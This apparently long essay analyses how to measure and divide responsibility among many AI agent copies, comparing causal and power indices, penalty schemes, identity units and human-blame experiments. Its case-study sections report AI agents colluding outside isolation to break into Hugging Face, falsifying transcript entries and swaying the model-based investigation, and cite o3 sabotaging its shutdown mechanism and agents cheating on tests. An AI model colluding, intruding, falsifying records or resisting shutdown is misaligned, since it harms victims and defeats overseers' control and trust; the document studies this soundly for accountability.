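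| Degree of responsibility | 1/1,000 | 1/500 | 1/10 | 1 |
| Sum of the degrees over all copies | 1 | 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Strong NESS index | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| Weak NESS index | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| Shapley value | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| Banzhaf index, not rescaled | 2 × 10^-301 | 0.025 | 5 × 10^-280 | 2 × 10^-301 |
| Average participation | 9 × 10^-305 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
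| Full responsibility for everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The values in the Shapley, Banzhaf and average participation rows are based on the assumption that any group of copies could have held back together without effort or sacrifice. The bottom row is a numerical version of Zimmerman's view, which he states without numbers.

The but-for test gives each copy zero responsibility whenever there is a surplus. The degree of responsibility rises as the surplus shrinks, and so does the sum across all copies. This sum equals the number of separate groups that could each have prevented the outage by stopping. When q is 501, stopping any 500 copies would have saved the server, and the 1,000 copies can be divided into two groups of 500. When q is 991, stopping any ten would have been enough, and the copies can be divided into 100 groups of ten.

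Both NESS indices count sets of copies. No single member is necessary in a set of more than q copies, so only sets of exactly q copies matter. Each copy belongs to about 10^299 such sets when q is 501, and to one when q is 1 or 1,000. Every copy has the same count, so each gets a thousandth of the total whatever the value of q. Under the Shapley value, a copy makes the difference only if it joins in position q. In a random order it is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions, so its share is also a thousandth.

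The Banzhaf index that Triantafyllou and colleagues study uses the same count as the weak NESS index but doesn't rescale it to sum to one. Each copy's index equals the chance that exactly q − 1 of the other 999 copies attack if each decides by tossing a fair coin. When q is 501, that chance is about 0.025, so the total blame for all 1,000 copies is about 25 times the harm. For the other three values of q, the chance is practically zero. Average participation assigns a total equal to the fraction of all groups of copies that could have prevented the outage, which is just over half when q is 501. When q is 1, only the group of all 1,000 could have prevented it.

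### Why a share is always 1/n

The two NESS indices and the Shapley value agree because each gives the same share to every copy that did the same thing, gives nothing to anyone else, and makes the shares sum to one. With n copies, each share must be 1/n, whatever the value of q. No measure that meets these conditions can distinguish an outage that needed all 1,000 requests from one that needed a single request.

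A winning voter's share depends on how many people voted for the winner, not on how many of those votes were surplus. The share falls from 1/6 in a 6–5 election to 1/11 in an 11–0 election, which seems to fit the intuition about elections that led Chockler and Halpern to their measure. But if the rules had required all eleven votes, each voter's share would still have been 1/11, although every vote would have been decisive.

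Someone who dislikes this result can reject the requirement that the numbers sum to one. Friedenberg and Halpern mention an argument of this kind by the philosopher David Cooper, who in 1968 compared some group outcomes to a stew in which no ingredient accounts for a specific part of the flavour. The server's outage is as indivisible as a flavour, but the comparison is only partly apt because the requests add up one by one, whereas the ingredients of a stew interact.

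The other option is to treat the copies unequally. Max-efficient rationality, which caps the blame of every group, allows any division of the blame when q is 1,000, including one that puts it all on a single copy. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore had to add a tie-breaking rule. Choosing the blamed copy by lottery doesn't help much, since every copy would still have an expected share of 1/1,000.

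### What has to give as copies multiply

The same arithmetic sets a more general limit. We might want a measure to meet three conditions:

- Equal treatment: copies that did the same thing get the same number.
- A bounded total: the numbers never add up to more than some fixed amount, T.
- A floor: no copy that contributed ever gets less than some fixed amount, f.

With n copies, the total is at least n × f, so all three conditions can hold only if n is at most T/f. If the total may not exceed 1 and no contributor may get less than 0.01, the limit is 100 copies. If an operator starts a 101st copy, the three conditions can no longer all hold.

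If responsibility is divided into shares, each copy's share can shrink towards zero as copies join. If every copy is fully responsible, the total grows without limit. Which of these happens with the degree of responsibility depends on how the harm scales. If 600 requests are always enough, each copy's degree shrinks towards zero as copies join, and the sum falls from 600 for 600 copies to 2.5 for 1,000 and 1.06 for 10,000. If the harm always needs all but nine of the copies, each copy's degree stays at 1/10 and the sum grows without limit.

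Which condition to drop depends on what the numbers are for. A bounded total matters if they stand for money, because the owner of a server worth $1 million shouldn't collect $1 billion from a thousand copies. It matters much less if they stand for guilt, at least on Zimmerman's view. The floor matters most when people would treat a tiny number as an excuse.

We can also treat agents unequally when they did different things, and groups of AI agents often include one with a special role. In Du and Chen's maths tests, three language models solved each problem in parallel and an aggregator combined their answers. A solver and the aggregator jointly caused 138 of the 145 failures. This partly reflects the setup, because the aggregator had a declared duty to combine the answers properly, and doing so would have prevented almost all of the failures.

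### One coordinator and a thousand workers

Suppose now that an attack needs a coordinator and at least one worker, and that the coordinator and 1,000 workers all act. The table gives the results.

| Measure | Coordinator | Each worker | All the workers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/1,000 | 1 |
| Strong NESS index | 1/2 | 1/2,000 | 1/2 |
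| Shapley value | 1,000/1,001 | 1/1,001,000 | 1/1,001 |
| Weak NESS index | almost 1 | about 10^-301 | about 10^-298 |
| Average participation | 1/1,001 | about 1/2,000 | about 1/2 |

The workers' figures come from the following counts:

- Degree of responsibility: a worker becomes decisive if the other 999 workers hold back. That takes 999 changes, so the degree is 1/1,000.
- Strong NESS index: each minimal sufficient set consists of the coordinator and one worker, so there are 1,000 of them. The coordinator belongs to all 1,000 and each worker belongs to one. The counts add up to 2,000, so a worker's share is 1/2,000.
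- Shapley value: a worker makes the difference only if the coordinator joins first and that worker joins second. The chance of this is 1/1,001 × 1/1,000, or about one in a million.
- Weak NESS index: a sufficient set needs a particular worker only if it contains the coordinator, that worker and nobody else, so each worker has a count of one. A set needs the coordinator if it contains the coordinator and any workers at all, and there are 2^1000 − 1 such sets. The counts add up to 2^1000 + 999, which is about 10^301.

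In the q = 1 column of the earlier table, where any one copy could take the server down without a coordinator, each copy got 1/1,000 on all four measures. The workers here do the same thing as those copies. Their degree of responsibility is still 1/1,000, because a worker is decisive only if the 999 others hold back. But their strong NESS share halves, their Shapley share falls by a factor of about a thousand, and their weak NESS share falls almost to zero.

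The fall in the weak index is hard to defend. As a group, the workers were just as necessary as the coordinator, since the attack would have failed without them. The weak index is also very sensitive to the number of workers. With one worker, the coordinator and the worker each get 1/2. With ten, each worker gets 1/1,033, against 1/20 on the strong index and 1/110 on the Shapley value. Beyond ten, each extra worker roughly halves every worker's share. Braham and van Hees chose the weak index because the strong one gave the smallest share to the most powerful of five voters. Here the strong index gives the more reasonable answer, so neither index is reliable in every case.

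The Shapley value is easier to defend because it measures the power to prevent the harm. The coordinator could have prevented it alone, while the workers could have done so only if all 1,000 had held back. Even so, if the workers could have held back together at no cost, they would deserve full blame as a group, but their shares add up to 1/1,001. Friedenberg and Halpern accept such mismatches, and deliberately don't require the shares of a smaller group's members to add up to that group's blame.

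Average participation errs in the opposite direction, by giving the workers too much responsibility. It gives each worker about 10^-304 without a coordinator, but about 1/2,000 with one. Half of all possible groups now include the coordinator and so could have stopped the attack. The measure splits the credit for that equally among each group's members, including workers who added nothing. Together, the workers therefore get most of the blame, although only the coordinator could have stopped the attack alone.

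### Charging each copy its share

A designer could turn any of these measures into a penalty by charging each copy its degree of responsibility times the cost of the harm. Suppose the outage costs $1,000,000, each copy gains $500 by sending its request, and one request is enough to cause the outage. If all 1,000 copies act, they gain $500,000 in total and cause $1,000,000 in damage.

If the designer charges each copy its share of the bill, a copy pays $1,000 to gain $500 when all thousand act. It pays more when fewer act, because they split the same total. Each copy therefore does best to abstain whatever the others do, which is the right result for the group. A but-for charge doesn't achieve this, because it falls to zero when two or more copies act.

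Shares work less well when the others won't change their behaviour. If a fault makes the other 999 copies send their requests, the outage will happen whatever the last copy does, so abstaining loses $500 without preventing any damage. The copy still abstains to avoid the charge, and the other 999 then pay $1,001 each instead of $1,000. This is a version of the mistake in Parfit's miners case, where counting shares leads people to join a rescue that doesn't need them. Charging by shares also breaks the condition that Triantafyllou and colleagues call performance monotonicity, because acting would improve the total by $500 but raise the copy's charge from zero to $1,000.

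They found a similar problem with the Shapley value in a simulation. One agent moved a piece across a grid with dangerous squares, and another could overrule its moves in exchange for a lower score. The overseer decided when to step in by estimating how reliable the first agent was. Ideally, the overseer's penalty would be lowest when its estimate was correct. This was true of penalties based on marginal contribution and average participation, but not of those based on the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index.

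If the outage needs 600 requests, it is no longer best for all the copies to abstain. Up to 599 of them can act without causing harm, for a total gain of $299,500. But identical copies that reason alike have no obvious way to choose which 599 should act. A designer who controls their shared policy could have each copy act with probability 0.55. About 550 would then act, and the chance of reaching 600 would be less than one in a thousand. Selfish copies facing the share penalty would raise that probability until acting was worth no more than abstaining, which would reduce the group's expected gain to zero.

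Penalties based on the degree of responsibility can add up to far more than the harm. When q is 991, each copy pays $100,000 and the total is $100 million. This would be absurd as compensation, but it may not matter in training, where the penalty is only a signal and nobody pays it. Friedenberg and Halpern think legal penalties also reflect considerations other than blameworthiness, so a penalty needn't equal a share of blame.

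With a coordinator, the choice of measure determines whether the workers have any reason to stop. Each worker pays $1,000 under the degree of responsibility, $500 under the strong NESS index (equal to its gain), about $1 under the Shapley value and almost nothing under the weak index. The last two measures put nearly the whole penalty on the coordinator. That is enough if the coordinator responds to penalties, but not if it is a human attacker or a hijacked system.

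### Scoring the measures

The table compares the measures on five criteria. A good measure should give every contributor a number above zero even when there are surplus copies, and its total should stay the same when more surplus copies join. A worker's number should survive when a coordinator joins. Copies that did nothing should get zero, and the numbers should be feasible to compute.

| Measure | Above zero despite a surplus | Stable total | Survives a coordinator | Zero for idle copies | Feasible to compute |
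|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, one check per copy |
| Degree of responsibility | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | If copies are interchangeable |
| Strong NESS index | Yes | Yes | Halved | Yes | If copies are interchangeable |
| Weak NESS index | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | If copies are interchangeable |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Barely | Depends on the version | If copies are interchangeable |
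| Average participation | Barely | No | No, it rises | Yes | If copies are interchangeable |

Giving every contributor more than zero blame conflicts with another reasonable condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues call a rule rational if it never gives a group more blame than the group could have prevented. When 600 of 1,000 requests are enough, no group of 400 copies could have saved the server, so a rational rule must give every such group zero. Every copy belongs to some group of 400, so every copy gets zero. They point out that a rule that never blames anyone meets all their conditions except that the blame must add up to the full loss. Such a rule provides no information, and it could have bad effects if agents then face no penalty for bad behaviour.

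A stable total also depends on knowing how many copies acted. Suppose an incomplete log shows only that between 600 and 1,000 did. A cautious auditor could follow the recommendation of Triantafyllou and colleagues and give each agent the lowest blame compatible with the evidence, a share of 1/1,000. If only 600 copies acted, the shares would add up to 0.6.

An operator can also add copies to change how a stable total is split. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) studies this problem in data markets, where a seller can duplicate its resource and pose as two sellers. In the cases it considers, a duplicate adds nothing to a group that already contains the original, as when one request is enough to cause the outage. Suppose two operators, A and B, run one copy each. The Shapley value gives each operator 1/2. If A starts a second copy, each of the three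 copies gets 1/3, so A's total rises to 2/3.

The paper proves that a player's total unrescaled Banzhaf index stays the same after one such duplication. In this example, A has 1/2 before and two copies with 1/4 each afterwards. This helps stop sellers from inflating their payments, but the index doesn't suit blame, because B's value falls from 1/2 to 1/4 although B did nothing different, and if A runs 1,000 copies, A's total is about 10^-298. Similarly, Du and Chen prove that an agent's degree of responsibility doesn't depend on how it divides its output among messages, but surplus copies still lower it.

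Whether idle copies bear any responsibility depends on which version of the Shapley value we use, as it did for the losing voters in the secret ballot. If another 1,000 copies could have attacked but didn't, forward responsibility gives each of the 2,000 copies 1/2,000, while causal responsibility gives the idle ones nothing.

The measures hardly differ in how hard they are to compute in these examples. With one coordinator and 1,000 workers, the only things that matter about a group are whether it includes the coordinator and how many workers it has, so there are 2,002 kinds of group to check instead of 2^1001 separate groups. Computation would be much harder if the copies had many different roles.

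The but-for test is the right measure for a copy that knows how the others will act and is deciding what to do. The degree of responsibility is better for an engineer, who needs to know how large the surplus was. Chockler and Halpern report that in program verification, many states with a low degree of responsibility suggest either an incomplete specification or redundant states. Similarly, if each copy has a low degree of responsibility for a useful task, that suggests the operator is running more copies than the task needs.

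Shares are the natural choice for splitting a bill. If the copies all did the same thing, we can divide by n without an index. If they had different roles, the choice of index can matter a great deal. For the $1,000,000 attack with a coordinator, the workers together would owe $500,000 under the strong NESS index and $999 under the Shapley value. The Shapley value has some support from law, though for a different kind of case. According to Friedenberg and Halpern, Ferey and Dehez applied it in 2016 to cases where the damage each defendant does depends on what earlier defendants did, and its results seemed to fit some earlier court decisions. In the attack, the workers are interchangeable and there is only one harm. A court would prefer the Shapley value if it wanted the charge to follow the power to prevent the attack, and the strong index if it thought the workers as a group were as important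 as the coordinator.

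## Whether copies of one model count as many agents or one

When responsibility is divided equally, the shares depend on whether copies, operators or models are counted as the agents. Suppose one operator runs 900 copies of a model, another runs 100, and each copy sends one request to a server, which goes down. If one request is enough to bring it down, each operator could have done so alone, so counting operators gives each a share of 1/2. Counting requests, or equivalently copies, gives the operators shares of 0.9 and 0.1. Counting models gives the whole share to the one model that both operators used.

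| What we count | 1 request needed | 600 needed | 950 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Requests | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Models | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If each operator counts as one agent, the smaller one bears no responsibility when 600 requests are needed, because the larger one's copies are enough without it. Braham and van Hees would count acts instead, as they did for the firm that bought another firm's toxins. That works well for dividing responsibility between the operators, but it treats 1,000 requests as 1,000 separate acts even if a single instruction produced them all.

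### One policy behind every copy

A small causal model shows what difference a common source makes. Call the weights and instructions that all the copies share their policy. The model has three kinds of variable:

- P is 1 if the policy leads a copy to attack, and 0 if it doesn't.
- C₁ to Cₙ stand for the n copies, and each copy does what the policy dictates, so Cᵢ = P.
- H is 1 (the server goes down) if at least q of the copies attack.

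If the policy P had been 0, no copy would have attacked and the server would have stayed up. The policy is therefore a but-for cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1 however many surplus copies there are. Under Halpern's modified definition, any set of n − q + 1 copies is also a joint cause, so each copy has a degree of 1/(n − q + 1). With 1,000 copies and 600 requests needed, each copy's degree is 1/401.

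Degrees of responsibility don't have to sum to one, so we can report them for both the policy and its copies. With shares, we have to choose between the policy and the copies, because giving shares to both would count the same requests twice.

The original definition gives each copy a different degree, 1/2, whenever there is a surplus, because a single change can make the copy decisive. We set P to 0 and hold 599 copies at their actual value, which is to attack. The other copies then stop, except for the one we are testing, and that copy becomes decisive. This contingency is strange because 599 copies attack against their own policy. But the figure of 1/401 also relies on a strange contingency, in which 400 copies hold back although their policy leads them to attack. If we rule out both, only the policy is left as a cause. A number for a single copy makes sense only if something could have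 stopped that copy without stopping the rest.

### Copies that see different inputs

Copies can act differently if they receive different inputs. Let Iᵢ be 1 if copy i receives an input that triggers an attack under this policy, and let Cᵢ = min(P, Iᵢ). If m copies receive such inputs, each of those copies and each of their inputs has a degree of responsibility of 1/(m − q + 1). The policy still has a degree of 1 if we compare it with a policy that never attacks.

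Suppose instead that 700 copies attack, 600 are needed, and 650 of the 700 inputs would also have misled the best available alternative policy. Replacing the policy would not have saved the server, because 650 copies would still have attacked. The policy becomes decisive only if 51 of those 650 copies also hold back, so its degree of responsibility falls to 1/52. This degree depends on which alternative we compare the policy with, and a developer will prefer to compare it with a rival model that would have done no better.

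Independence also matters for the degree of blame, which depends on what an agent could have expected. Suppose one request is enough to cause the outcome, and each of 1,000 copies has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of receiving a triggering input. A copy that receives one can expect to be acting alone or nearly alone, and its degree of blame is about 0.63. If it knows that all the others received the same input, its degree of blame is 0.001. The more alike the copies are, the less blame each one gets, while the policy's degree stays at 1. This is a good reason to assess the policy when copies act in unison.

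### Copy, model, operator or developer

Engineers who design identity systems for AI agents have the clearest case for counting copies separately. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) defines an instance as the running software and model together with its own state, memory and history, so two copies with the same weights differ once their histories do. The framework therefore gives every copy its own identifier, even if it runs for only a few seconds, and records which agent it came from. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that the same configuration may run as thousands of instances at once, and that an attacker can insert instructions or steal an agent's credentials without changing the model. To shut down only a hijacked copy, an operator has to be able to tell it apart from the others.

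The model is the better unit for repairs, because every copy shares any flaw in the weights and retraining can fix it for all of them. But in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus the software that gives it tools and turns its outputs into actions. Two agents can therefore share a model and still behave very differently.

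Counting operators makes sense for compensation, because operators have money and decide how many copies to run. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call the task of tying each AI action to a human "thin" identification, and compare it to the rules that make banks identify their customers. This can be difficult. In their opening example, a household's AI agent starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

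Reid and colleagues add that who can prevent a failure depends on who governs the agents. One organisation may control all of them, several may have agreed on common rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. In the last two cases, no operator can stop the agents that others run.

The case for counting the developer is that it chose the training and is often the only party that can change the weights. Suppose both operators needed the developer's weights, and either operator's copies were enough to cause the harm. The developer then has a degree of responsibility of 1, and each operator has 1/2. Dividing shares among the three gives the developer 1/2 on the strong NESS index, 3/5 on the weak index and 2/3 on the Shapley value. The coordinator in the last section was in the same position. But the weights were also necessary for everything useful the copies did,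 so the developer's causal share is a poor guide to blame unless the training was careless.

Arbel and colleagues think none of these units is always the right one for governing AI agents directly. They want to sort AIs into groups with stable, coherent goals, which they call "thick" identification. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna gets blamed for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as either succeeds, the law has to punish both. By this reasoning, a thousand copies are one agent if they don't care which of them succeeds, and a thousand agents if each cares only about its own task.

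There is little evidence about which description fits current models. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said the computer held their only copy and they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies, but the added sentence may just have made the shutdown sound more serious.

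They propose to let the right groups form by themselves. Their "A-corp" would be a company owned by identifiable humans and run by AIs, and it could act only with a digital certificate. The AIs in control would have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since others might waste the company's money and computing power. Companies that chose badly would eventually go broke. This seems more promising for contracts than for break-ins, because an AI doesn't need a certificate to attack a server. The law would also have to hold a company answerable for anything that ran on its computers.

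### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. A Greek report by Newsbeast, *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, gives the number that took part as 688.

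Reports have counted the attackers in the Hugging Face hack in several ways. In July, OpenAI said that two of its AI systems had gone rogue, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* says that earlier reports had described a single rogue agent. OpenAI's August report referred only to "agents" and an "automated agent collective", though the company accepted the investigators' figure of over 700. An equal share of responsibility would be 1/2 for each of two systems, about 1/700 for each agent, and 1 for the collective or the company.

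The model with one shared policy only partly fits this case. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents based on several models, and most never joined the others. Inputs mattered, since the agents that looked for ways to cheat on their test had usually received an impossible task by accident. But most of the agents that were in contact with one another during the attack took part in it. Newsbeast reports that many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway, with few exceptions. Agents in the same situation behaved fairly uniformly, even though their behaviour wasn't the result of a single policy.

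Some evidence also supports counting the group as one agent. Some agents risked failing their own tests to get information for the others, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that agents described this as "sacrificing" themselves for the swarm. These agents resemble the twins who don't mind which of them succeeds. But according to Wijk and colleagues, some of them believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had less to lose.

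### Why nobody can compute the shares

No published account gives the number of agents the attack needed. If the 700 agents had been interchangeable, each agent's degree of responsibility could be anything from 1/700, if one was enough, to 1, if the attack needed all of them. Wijk and colleagues say that the agents together reached some milestones that none could have reached alone, but we can't tell from that how many were necessary.

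The agents were also not interchangeable. One agent coordinated much of the work that led up to the attack. It sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Assigning each agent a 1/700 share of responsibility would ignore these differences. But it would also be hard to treat the coordinator as decisive, since other agents sent about nine-tenths of the assignments.

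The records aren't enough to determine who did what. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but these left out a small fraction of the relevant activity. About 7% of the transcripts they checked contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. Manual analysis was "completely infeasible" in the time they had, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident that they would have. Wijk told The Indian Express that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the AI analysis.

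We also don't know the full size of the harm. Newsbeast's *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure but did not disclose what the attack cost.

### Who has had to answer for the attack

Hugging Face informed the police when it disclosed the attack, and OpenAI acknowledged about a week later that the system was its own. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so nobody had to choose between them. It admitted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The admission concerns its monitoring, which wouldn't appear in any count of requests.

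Wijk and colleagues explained what the agents did but did not divide the blame. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack, and OpenAI set the period they were to examine.

In early September, companies still reported such incidents voluntarily. US Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, called for mandatory reporting. Lawmakers had also proposed bills that would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. These proposals would put duties on companies without requiring anyone to work out each copy's share of responsibility.

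According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether different instances colluded and whether the misbehaviour came from particular training runs. Investigating collusion requires evidence about individual copies, while the question about training concerns the model and its developer.

### What an audit can trace to one agent

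Auditors can trace individual actions better than they can trace their causes. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) say in *Auditable Agents* that an audit must establish what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Responsibility often runs along a chain from a user to an agent to the tools and services the agent uses. A log may show that agent B requested some data but not that agent A had given it the task. Nian and colleagues say that the problem of tracing who caused an outcome across such chains "remains largely open". When several agents cause an outcome jointly, an auditor has to reconstruct part of a network instead of a chain.

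Better records would help, and they need not add much delay. In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and adding it to a tamper-evident record took a median of 8.3 extra milliseconds. But only two of the existing approaches they surveyed protected their records this way. If a log leaves out a necessary detail, such as whether anyone approved an action, adding other details won't show whether the agent broke the rule.

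Without a reliable record, investigators often have to use a language model to read the logs. Du and Chen, who built Audita, cite a benchmark in which the best such methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

Audita relies on signed messages instead. Its record shows one agent if 1,000 copies sign with the same digital key, and 1,000 agents if each copy has its own. Whoever hands out the keys therefore decides what counts as one agent before anything goes wrong. If messages are missing, Audita reports a range for each agent's degree of responsibility. Deleting messages can widen that range, but it can't raise the lower end for an agent whose own messages all pass verification.

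These guarantees assume that the agents influence one another only through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a key. The Hugging Face agents communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, so a record of approved messages would have missed much of what mattered. Audita can rerun an incident exactly only if it can reproduce the whole system, including the model weights. If the model runs on another company's servers, Audita can offer only statistical evidence.

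### What would settle the choice

Investigators could answer part of the question by running the same model in the same situation many times, then changing only the task, and then changing only the model. If one model attacked in nearly every run and other models didn't, there would be good reason to focus on that model and its developer. If every model attacked when given an impossible task, whoever set the task would bear more responsibility. If runs of the same model in the same situation often differed, the individual copies would matter more. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which would make such tests possible.

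A thousand copies could count as some number of agents between one and a thousand, depending on how similarly they behave. Statisticians use the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)r) to find how many independent observations n equally correlated ones are equivalent to, where r is the correlation between any two. For 1,000 copies with a correlation of 0.1, this gives about 10. But the formula doesn't tell us which copies belong to which of the ten "agents", and the copies might be correlated only because they all had the same task.

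No experiment can determine who should pay, so lawmakers or the parties to a contract would have to choose the unit. They would have to do so before any harm occurs, because afterwards everyone will favour the count that lowers their own share. The operator with 900 copies would want to count operators and pay half, while the operator with 100 would want to count requests and pay a tenth.

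## How people and courts assign blame among many

Several of the measures rest on intuitions about small cases, such as an 11–0 election or a committee of five. Psychologists have tested such intuitions by asking people to rate how responsible each member of a small team is, and economists have studied how people act when no one's choice is certain to decide the outcome. Courts have had to decide what someone owes for a tiny part in a large harm.

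### The triangle game

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (*Spreading the blame*, 2010) were the first to test the degree of responsibility against people's judgments. Sixty-nine participants each played ten rounds of a computer game in a team with three simulated players. In each round, every player had to count the triangles in a complicated diagram shown for 12 seconds. Participants then saw each player's error and whether the team had won, and rated each player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10.

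The rule for winning varied between participants. Some teams lost if the four errors added up to more than 6, and some lost if any player was off by more than 2. Others won only if at least one player got exactly the right answer.

Suppose a team wins only if nobody is off by more than 2. John is off by 4, Toby by 3, Mark by 2 and Kathy by 1, so the team loses. Three simple theories give the following ratings.

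| Player | Error | In proportion to the error | But-for test | Degree of responsibility × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Toby | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Mark | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kathy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The degree of responsibility matched participants' ratings best. Its median correlation with a participant's ratings was 0.61, against 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for the size of the error. It gave the closest fit for 52 of the 69 participants, and the size of the error gave the closest fit for the other 17.

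This is good evidence that people don't clear everyone when a loss is overdetermined, but weaker evidence for the formula. Participants also gave more blame for bigger errors when the difference had no effect on the result, although such differences don't change the degree. In a round like the one above, John and Toby get 1/2 each whether we use the degree or divide the blame equally among the players who failed.

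### Substitutes and complements

Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, separated the two explanations by giving the players different roles. In their first experiment, 83 education students read about four chefs in a television contest. A and B each cook a starter, C cooks the main course and D cooks the dessert. The team wins if at least one starter, the main course and the dessert all succeed. A and B are substitutes because the team needs only one good starter. A and C are complements because the team needs both a good starter and a good main course.

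In the second experiment, 61 psychology students judged a team with the same structure playing a dot-clicking game. The table gives the average blame for A when the team lost. Zultan and colleagues did not test the weak NESS index or the Shapley value, but we can calculate both if we treat a failure as an act that helps to cause the loss.

| Who succeeded | Blame for A, chefs (7-point scale) | Blame for A, clicking (0–10) | Degree of responsibility | Equal division among those who failed | Weak NESS index | Shapley value |
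|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.55 | 5.75 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Only B | 4.46 | 3.69 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Only C | 5.43 | 6.00 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| C and D | – | 6.95 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Three players fail whether B or C succeeds, so dividing blame equally gives A the same share in both cases. Participants blamed A clearly less when B succeeded. People therefore consider how the contributions combine, as well as how many players failed.

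The degree of responsibility differs from participants' judgments in two ways. It predicts that A's blame rises when C alone succeeds, but participants blamed A about the same. When all four fail, everyone's degree is 1/3, but participants blamed C and D more than A and B.

Zultan and colleagues explain the second result by counting routes. If all four fail, the only shortest way to make A decisive is to suppose that C and D had succeeded. For C there are two ways, because we can suppose that D succeeded along with either A or B. They therefore replace k, the smallest number of changes, with

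N = 1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/nₘ),

where the n's are the lengths of the m separate routes, and set responsibility at 1/(N + 1). Here A still gets 1/3. C has two routes of two changes each, so N is 1 and C gets 1/2.

They tested this on 40 people recruited online. For the new team to succeed, D had to succeed, together with either C or both A and B. The table shows each measure next to the average blame, on a scale from 0 to 20, when all four failed.

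| Player | Blame | Degree of responsibility | Counting routes | Strong NESS index | Weak NESS index | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 19.25 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 7/12 |
| C | 15.35 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 3/10 | 1/4 |
| B | 13.35 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/12 |
| A | 13.00 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/12 |

Counting routes gives the right order, but so do the weak index and the Shapley value, which existed decades earlier as measures of voting power. The strong index ranks C above D, even though no team could win without D. Braham and van Hees rejected this index for the same kind of mistake.

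The weak index and the Shapley value also explain why participants blamed C less when B succeeded (11.87) than when everyone failed (15.35), a result that surprised the experimenters and that none of the models in the study predicts. When B succeeds, C's share falls from 3/10 to 1/5 on the weak index and from 1/4 to 1/6 on the Shapley value.

But the shares badly mispredict participants' ratings of one player. When B's starter succeeds, A's bad starter doesn't contribute to the loss, so A's share is zero. Participants still gave A 3.69 out of 10 in the clicking game. Chockler and Halpern's original measure gives A 1/4, because it allows us to suppose that B's starter failed while the main course and dessert succeeded. Halpern's later definitions rule that out and give A zero. The ratings therefore look closer to the original definition, which assigns some responsibility to bystanders that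 Halpern's revisions were meant to exclude. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, likewise conclude that people sometimes hold individuals responsible when their contribution made no relevant difference. Participants may have blamed A for cooking badly, regardless of the team's result.

### How important someone looked beforehand

When all four players on a team fail, each player's degree of responsibility depends on how many successes the team needed. If one success would have been enough to win, each failure was decisive and each player's degree is 1. If all four had to succeed, the loss is overdetermined and each player's degree is 1/4.

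People judged these cases the other way round. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) reports an experiment in which 40 online participants blamed a player more in the team where all four had to succeed. Dividing blame equally doesn't explain this either, since each player's share would be 1/4 in both teams.

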